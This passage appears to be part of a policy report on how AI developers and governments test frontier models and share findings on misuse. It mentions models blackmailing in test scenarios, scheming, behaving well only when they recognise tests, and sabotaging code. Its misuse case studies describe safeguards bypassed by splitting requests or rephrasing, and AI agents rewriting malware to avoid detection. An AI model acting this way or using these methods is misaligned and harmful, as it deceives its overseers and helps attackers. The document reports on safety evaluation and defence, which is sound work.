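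Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models had similar problems. Anthropic had built the blackmail scenarios with Claude's known tendencies in mind, so the low rates for o3 and o4-mini may understate how readily those models would blackmail someone in a scenario designed for them. But its testing software did not run reasoning models the way OpenAI recommended, which may have made them look worse on other tests. It is hard to know how far these biases cancel out.

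There was also no neutral grader. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarize and score the conversations, including those with Claude's competitors. OpenAI's automated grader made mistakes about every model, but more often about Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. One prompt was a question about how a landlord could keep out babies, old people and disabled people without saying so. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which flatly refused, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to screen tenants lawfully. OpenAI found such errors by reading many of the answers, and reported them even though this helped its rival. That is reassuring, but the correction depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

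Each company also chose which tests to run and which results to publish. Outsiders can't tell whether either left out embarrassing results, perhaps to protect the relationship. The joint publication suggests at least some coordination, and two companies that expect to test each other again have reason to avoid harsh criticism.

The restriction to released models is probably the most important limit. By the time a competitor can test a released model, the public is already using it. Testing before release would give the developer time to fix what the competitor found, but would also show the competitor an unreleased model. The results of the 2025 exercise came out about seven weeks after testing ended, by which time OpenAI had launched GPT-5. The companies also mainly tested what models were inclined to do and did not try to measure the most dangerous things they could do, which is a large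 part of what a rival or a government would want to know about a new model.

### Terms of service

Most frontier developers are also potential customers of one another. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its service to build a competing product, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Read broadly, this ban could cover much of OpenAI's safety testing of Claude, because whatever OpenAI learned from the tests might improve its next model.

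Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access after the tests but before the results were published. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the decision became public on August 1, 2025. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Christopher Nulty, an Anthropic spokesperson, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5 and called this a direct violation of the terms. OpenAI called its use "industry standard" and the decision disappointing.

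Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that both companies also said the dispute was unrelated to their joint exercise. This is believable, since they published the results together four weeks later. But the exception for safety work is hard to apply. Suppose OpenAI tests jailbreaks on Claude, notices that Claude resists one kind especially well, and trains its next model to do the same. That is a safety evaluation, but it also improves a competing product. If the two companies disagree about how to classify such work, Anthropic still controls the access.

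Concern about distillation makes this testing harder still. A thorough safety test involves thousands of conversations with a rival's model, many of them on dangerous subjects and some of them generated automatically. A developer watching for distillation would find that pattern suspicious in an ordinary account. The test also gives the tester a large collection of the rival model's answers, which it could use to train its own model.

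### Attempts since 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to arrange another round in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short summary of that report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have tested the other's models for vulnerabilities or potential dangers. They would have had API access to released models but not to unreleased ones. Each also promised not to keep the other's data, which would have made distillation harder if the promise covered the models' answers.

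OpenAI and Anthropic drew up contracts to test each other's models but dropped the deal for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. Ehsan suspects that lawyers weighed an immediate commercial cost against a safety benefit shared by everyone. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody involved has confirmed it. The idea has prominent supporters. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed something similar at a conference, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called it "the smartest safety idea in months". OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued in 2025 that this kind of collaboration was becoming more important, as reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025). Yet neither xAI nor Microsoft has published a mutual exercise with a competitor.

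Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has not published one either. The standards body that Google is planning with Anthropic and OpenAI is a separate project. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information.

Anthropic has also continued testing that needs no agreement with a rival. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 blackmail tests, describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic and one at UK AISI, but none works for a rival developer.

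Amazon's discovery of the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026 is harder to classify. It resembles a cross-developer evaluation and was much faster than the 2025 exercise, but there is no sign that the two companies had agreed in advance what Amazon could do with such a finding. A testing agreement would need to settle which models the tester may test, whom it may tell about its findings, and how soon.

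### Evaluators that work with several developers

An independent evaluator, which has no competing model to sell, can do some of the same work. Apollo Research published a set of scheming tests in December 2024 and later ran them on newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which was not part of the exchange between the other two. According to a post listed in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, the more capable models schemed more.

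Evaluators can also carry methods from one company to another. Apollo helped OpenAI design the scheming tests that OpenAI ran on Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. OpenAI found the exercise fairly easy to run but wanted more standardized testing tools. It suggested that independent evaluators, including the American and British government institutes, could help provide them.

An evaluator may also see information that a developer would not show a competitor. Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the report because they could help people misuse AI or would reveal commercially sensitive information, but it showed all of them to METR, the non-profit evaluator. METR (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked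 them accurately.

An outside evaluator can share methods among developers more easily than findings. METR's review of Anthropic's report gives the public some assurance about what Anthropic withheld, but it does not give OpenAI or Google the withheld information. METR could use what it learned about assessing such a report when it works with another developer, but presumably could not repeat the confidential passages.

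Developers can share test methods without a private arrangement by publishing their tools. Anthropic later released Petri, a free auditing tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A company can use Petri to run a competitor's test methods on an unreleased model without showing the model to anyone, but outsiders don't see the results unless the company publishes them.

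Tests can also become less useful as models improve. Apollo expects the most capable models to recognize tests increasingly often. A model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test could pass several developers' tests, so evaluators will need to keep writing new scenarios as well as sharing existing ones.

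## Government testing before a model is released

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given government testers access to their unreleased models, though they have not given each other access. Pre-deployment access lets an outside evaluator test a model before its public release, while the developer can still change it or limit who gets it.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements to give the government access to their models in 2024. The agreements covered new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*.

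### How a test works

The developer first has to provide a suitable version of the model. CAISI often gets one with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens would also keep testers from seeing what information the model could give about them. But testers checking whether the filter works need the version customers will use. They may also want earlier versions, since a flaw is easier to fix before the model is finished. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

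The testers then ask the model questions with known answers. Usually another model grades its responses and a person checks the grading. The testers also give the model software tools and a task, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and let it work until it succeeds or runs out of steps. In a third kind of test, a scientist watches the model work and probes what it can and can't do.

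The agreements of May 2026 allow some of this work to take place on classified systems. A question that would reveal whether a model understands weapons design may itself be secret, so testers can't type it into an ordinary commercial service. Staff from other agencies may join the tests. According to NIST, the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across the government, also gives CAISI regular feedback.

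After testing, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do. The public sees only what the institute or the developer publishes. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal expected CAISI to continue testing and keep working with other agencies.

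### What testers can't learn from the model

Testing a model doesn't show an institute everything the developer knows about it. In a few weeks, an institute can measure how well a model writes attack code, but it may not discover that an earlier version hid its mistakes during training, that a filter failed in an internal trial, or that a customer got around the same safeguard on the previous model. The developer's staff may have known these things for months. If they don't share what they know, the testers may spend much of their time rediscovering it or miss it altogether.

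Some developers have let the institutes do more than query a model. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes "deep system access" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 work with the two institutes. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support information sharing. Neither description shows whether developers must share their own test results, including unfavorable ones, so a government could have an unreleased model on its own computers without knowing its developer's most important findings about it.

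### The joint test of o1

The best-documented early example is the test of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The American and British institutes tested it together and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release on December 5, 2024. On December 18, they published an overview, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and a longer technical report.

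The institutes ran separate tests in three areas: cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped the US institute with the cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. To judge whether o1 was a real advance, the institutes compared it with two older OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

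| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The third row shows an average score, where 0% means o1 did not improve the model it was working on and 100% means it matched the best improvement by humans. The other rows show the share of tasks solved.

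Overall, o1 performed about as well as the older models, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others could. On the US institute's multiple-choice biology questions, it did about as well as the best of the older models. It did better when the testers gave it specialized biology software, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute tested biology too but did not publish those findings.

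The two sets of cyber results conflict. o1 completed 18 tasks on the American test, compared with 14 for the best older model. It did worse than the best older model on apprentice-level tasks in the British test, which included 32 private challenges as well as 15 public ones. Someone who saw only one set of results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, which is a good reason to have more than one institute test a model. The institutes also warned that small differences might be due to chance.

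The version of o1 they tested often had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but acknowledged that a version better at using tools might have scored higher on many of the tests. They made no claims about other versions of o1. They called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited, though the overview does not give the number of days they had.

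The overview mentions no change that OpenAI made because of the test. Since o1 had shown little new ability, there may have been nothing urgent to change. The exercise showed that two governments could compare one company's unreleased model with rival models on the same tasks and report back before the launch, which the 2025 exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI could not do.

### Fixes in 2025

Better evidence of practical results came the following year. According to NIST (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts in September 2025 of security improvements they had made because of research and tests that CAISI carried out with UK AISI. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites on a customer's behalf. A skilled attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other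 sites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The AI Security Institute says it works closely with developers to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. The public record of this work identifies both the organizations that found the flaws and the companies that fixed them, which is more than the public record shows for the Frontier Model Forum. But the companies chose what to disclose and had reason to choose cases that ended well.

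It is harder to know how much such work has improved safeguards in general. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI security, told CyberScoop that commercial models were becoming harder to jailbreak with each release, but developers' own research and reports from outsiders would also have contributed to that.

### The American agreements of 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release and do related research. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight of new models.

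By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is a substantial number for such a small center, but it probably includes tests of models already on the market, since the agreements cover testing both before and after release. CAISI did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release or how many led a developer to change something.

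*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal reviews. Hale's (2026) article about the administration's pressure on the company was headlined *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, which suggests that an agreement was near, but no announcement that Meta signed appears to have followed. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Meta among the companies taking part in a newer testing framework, but this does not mean that Meta has signed an agreement with CAISI.

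### Executive Order 14409

President Trump established the newer framework on June 2, 2026, through the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials.

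A participating developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, before attackers have the same tool.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though many accounts describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so a developer could give the government its full 30 days and still wait months to sell the model to the public.

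The order is narrower than CAISI's work in one respect, because its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not be covered. The order provides for access to models but doesn't mention the developer's own test results. The government can share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model crossed the threshold without learning exactly what the model did to cross it.

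The order moved much of the responsibility away from CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, while the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal story, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced that the framework was finished on August 3. According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), the White House had given few details of the tests or how it would report the results. Interest was high because OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

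The next day officials briefed selected companies and told them the government would not publish the framework. It was expected to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order keeps the benchmarking process classified, but that the framework as a whole is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

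In early September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the secret AI review framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). They argued that secrecy helped the largest companies, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon produced 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

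CBS News (2026) confirmed on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. The White House Accord, which the president and several developers signed later that month, is a separate set of voluntary commitments.

### Who tests first

Britain's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended on Washington. In June, after the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from both models, the British government asked for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

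On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organizations had received it. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so the omission could have been an isolated decision by Anthropic.

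Later in September it became known that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the reason was that "they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the more practical reason that officials wanted to secure American systems before developers shared them with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

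The companies did not object, according to a Politico report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kommersant also writes that Anthropic limited British access to Mythos 5.1 after the White House's request. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, since Kommersant puts the request in late September and Anthropic had released the model on the 1st. The White House may have made an earlier private request, but no one has confirmed it.

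On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself and that developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal did not require any company to submit a model.

The American position has some logic, because a model that finds unknown security holes is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional organization with access is another place it could leak from. But the testers lose little by working at the same time, and they may catch each other's mistakes, as the o1 test suggests. If Britain has to wait while the US takes its full 30 days, and the developer launches immediately afterwards, Britain could have no time to test.

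The US also loses information by excluding UK AISI. In April the institute published a test of an early version of Mythos, the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, and American companies and officials could read the result. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and added that UK AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI.

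Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected more such decisions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than the next two years "unserious".

### The international network

The same dependence affects the wider network of government institutes, which formed in 2024. That November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint testing exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone could already download the model, so the institutes did not need Meta's permission to test it.

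Joint tests can show whether institutes get the same result from the same model, and they give smaller countries practice they could not easily get alone. They can also cover more languages than one institute would. But the most capable models mostly can't be downloaded. The network can test those before release only if American companies agree and, after September 2026, probably only if the White House does not object.

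Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis. According to The Next Web, Washington could see a British-led network that relies on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

### Is the testing really voluntary?

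Critics disagree about whether the government has too little power over developers or too much. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory tests. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

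Both have a point. No law makes a developer submit a model, and Meta stayed outside CAISI's agreements while its main American rivals joined. But a company that refuses may worry about how the government will respond. In June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, as AP (2026) reported the next day. It had good reason to take the request seriously, because the administration had cut off foreign access to Fable 5 two weeks earlier.

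IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House statement calling the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The order states that its section on testing does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, but this limit applies only to that section. The government restricted Fable 5 through export controls, which the order does not change.

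Political control could also make the tests less informative. A developer that expects officials to block a worrying model has a reason to submit it late, share as little as possible about it, or avoid asking whether it is covered. Mandatory testing would deal with late submission and the failure to ask about coverage, but a developer could still hand over the model and say little about what its own staff had found.

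The administration also plans to review only closed models, which a company keeps on its own systems, according to people familiar with a White House meeting who were quoted in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. This leaves out models that anyone can download, even though their developers can't withdraw them if a flaw turns up later. The government can test these models without permission after release, but by then it is too late to keep a dangerous one private.

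### Time, staff and secrecy

Thirty days is short for testing a model that can work for hours on a single task. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90. According to Chatham House, the administration reportedly shortened the period after lobbying. A longer review would give testers time to design new tests and repeat surprising results, but the delay could also help foreign competitors. After China's Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* quoted former White House AI adviser David Sacks warning that the US could lose the AI race if it bogged itself down. Testing several versions during development would ease this problem because the final review could build on earlier results.

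CAISI's small budget and frequent changes of leadership make short deadlines harder to meet. One director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, reportedly lost the job after four days. The NSA and other agencies can supply specialists, but they have other duties, and knowing computer security or biology doesn't necessarily make them good at testing AI. If Brundage is right that UK AISI has greater capacity, the cheapest way for the US to get more testing would be to have UK AISI do some of it.

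There are good reasons to keep some of the work secret. If the test questions became public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and high scores would mean less. Attackers could also use detailed results to choose a model. But these reasons apply less to the rules of the process, such as who qualifies as a trusted partner or how a developer can challenge a decision. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. Some in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about.

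The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no one outside to catch its errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the government would keep control of the final decision and the classified tests. The extra step would take time in a review limited to 30 days, but it would let people with the necessary clearance check the NSA's work without making the tests public.

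## Published reports on criminal and state misuse

Government testers can measure what an unreleased model could do for an attacker, but actual misuse can be observed only once attackers have accounts. Developers publish some of what they see in voluntary threat-intelligence reports, which describe how criminals or states misused a company's models and how the company responded. Because the reports are public, developers outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), such as xAI and Mistral, can read them, but so can the attackers they describe.

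On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its most detailed report so far, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, weapons software and distillation.

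### How investigators build a case

An investigation can start with an automated alert, an investigator's own search or a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner, tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda network in the Central African Republic. The network's producer used Claude to write pro-Russian stories, which a local radio station broadcast every day.

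A single account may look harmless, so investigators look for others run by the same people. They compare the accounts' internet connections, the websites they supply and the instructions they reuse. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account and a French advertising agency because the sites shared a hosting setup. In Bangladesh, a person making fake news for livestreams rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection.

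Mundane clues can help attribute a campaign to the people behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who wrote emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy but typed their prompts in the simplified characters normally used in mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. Operators at three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their employers in conversations with Claude.

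Investigators check such clues against public sources and state how confident they are. Anthropic was highly confident that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, but it could not tie an anti-torpedo weapons project in China to any particular organization.

The company then bans the accounts and adjusts its automated detection to catch the same behavior if the users return. A ban doesn't always end the operation. A consultant who apparently worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring the country's roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

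Anthropic may also warn people outside the company. After a series of thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to release it, Anthropic contacted victims, authorities and industry partners. For most cases, it reports only that it shared intelligence "where appropriate".

### What the reports contain and leave out

A typical case study describes who the actor seems to be, whom they targeted, what they used the model for and how much harm they did. Anthropic also tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of a cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. Anthropic put the Central African radio operation in category four.

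Some case studies describe how safeguards failed, which may be the most useful part for a rival. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the job into small, innocent-looking pieces. In one of several linked cases involving Chinese security agencies, Claude refused to write a report for suppressing unrest, but the user got around the refusal by rephrasing. In another, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. OpenAI or Google could try the same approaches on their own models.

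Many of Anthropic's cases also include technical indicators, such as internet addresses, domain names and social media handles, that identify an attacker's equipment or accounts. A security team can search its own records for these indicators. Anthropic lists them in tables. For the French agency's network, it published a sample of the fake sites and offered the full list separately. OpenAI's February 2026 report gives many of its leads in the text, as hashtags, persona names and screenshots of posts, which an investigator has to pick out by hand.

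A machine-readable file is more convenient because security software can load it directly. Meta posted one in 2023 for Spamouflage, a Chinese influence network. OpenAI linked to that file in February 2026 when it traced a related campaign.

The reports usually leave out most victims' names, the full conversations and the exact workings of the detection systems. There are good reasons for this, since others could copy a successful prompt and account records raise privacy problems. Leaving out dates is harder to justify. Readers often can't tell when a company first noticed an operation, banned the accounts or warned anyone else.

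The reports also give little idea of how common misuse is. Anthropic's separate analysis of cyberattack techniques drew on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The detailed case studies can have covered only a small fraction of these accounts.

### How the companies' reports differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a recognizable series.

| Company | Newest report | Earlier reports since the start of 2025 | Main evidence |
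|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 8, 2026 | February, June and October 2025; February, June, August and September 2026 | Use of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API |
| Anthropic | September 10, 2026 | March, August and November 2025 | Use of Claude |
| Google | November 16, 2026 | January and November 2025; February, May and September 2026 | Use of Gemini, investigations of break-ins and other research |

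OpenAI, which used to publish collections of cases every few months, now also issues short reports on one or two operations. For example, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers a single campaign built around a supposed expert institute in Israel. Shorter reports can come out sooner because a finished case doesn't have to wait for the others. Anthropic's last two reports were ten months apart, although the newer one is much broader than OpenAI's.

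The newest report in OpenAI's series, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a front think tank in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed this campaign in category five of the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level, and shared information on both campaigns with authorities. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real news outlets published under fake bylines.

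Google has a wider view of cyberattacks than a company that sees only its own model's users. It owns Mandiant, which organizations call in after a break-in, and its threat-intelligence group covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. The group's newest report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes attackers moving from basic prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own.

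In May, the group announced its first known case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw the maker doesn't know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that finding it early may have prevented the attack. The software's maker and users had more to gain from that warning than rival AI developers did.

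Microsoft also sees attacks from the victims' side, because so many organizations use its software. In July 2026, its threat-intelligence team published a report on CaptiveCrunch, its name for a method of stealing data and delivering malware. In September, Anthropic reported that Russian spies had used the method through hotel Wi-Fi and relied on Claude at every stage of their operations. Microsoft's readers could start defending against the method in July, but other AI developers had no public account of how the spies used a model until September.

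### Three cases

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations and extort money from them. The agent searched for targets, collected passwords, entered networks, chose which data to steal and studied victims' finances to set the ransom, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). The criminal hit 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025), which summarized a report in The Verge.

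Other companies that offer programming agents could learn what such a crime looks like to the provider. An agent that tests passwords might be doing legitimate security work, but not if it goes on to analyze a hospital's accounts and write a ransom note. A developer could design an alert for that sequence without knowing the criminal's identity or equipment.

The November 2025 report concerned a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to the training company AI CERTs. It advised defenders to watch for unusual sequences of requests that follow the stages of an attack. Ten months later, Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same method, and that anyone could download free tools that reproduced much of it. The November report had given other developers early notice of the method.

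The Russian espionage operation in the September 2026 report shows why indicators can go out of date. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrote detected malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole a complete software kit for a military drone's vision system. Anthropic's evidence was consistent with public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

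Security companies normally slow attackers down by publishing the signature of a malicious program, which forces the attackers to rewrite it. When an AI agent can do the rewriting, a list of known signatures may be useless soon after it is published. A description of the attacker's behavior could stay useful to other AI developers for longer. For example, it could describe an account that repeatedly tests a program against antivirus software and changes only the parts the software catches. Anthropic said it had shared intelligence from its cyber cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but it did not name the recipients or say how long before the public they received it.

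### Actors who use several companies' models

By October 2025 OpenAI was increasingly finding people who combined several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the resulting videos. Anthropic had the same problem with the fake-news producer in Bangladesh, who had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not generate images, so another company's model probably made them.

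A company may also be unable to follow a campaign after its model refuses to help with it. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, though hardly anyone had viewed them.

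OpenAI learned what had happened only because the user came back. If the user had gone to Claude or Gemini for the planning, OpenAI would have had a record of the refused request and a competitor would have had the finished plan. By combining these records, the companies could have seen that the user had only moved the work elsewhere after the refusal. But the user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that the operation ran on its own computers. Developers cannot monitor models run this way, so sharing records would not have revealed that part of the work.

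The best example of cooperation comes from Kenya. OpenAI noticed people returning to its service after earlier misuse and alerted Anthropic, which found an account using Claude to write political posts in batches of exactly 50. The operator wanted the posts to look like the opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic banned the account and built detection for its pattern of behavior.

This is a named case in which one developer's warning led another to act. The Frontier Model Forum's public account of its first year includes no such case. Anthropic did not say whether the tip came through the forum or how long it took to arrive. The operation was also minor, with no sign that it reached any real audience, so it is weak evidence of whether companies would share a more serious or embarrassing finding as readily.

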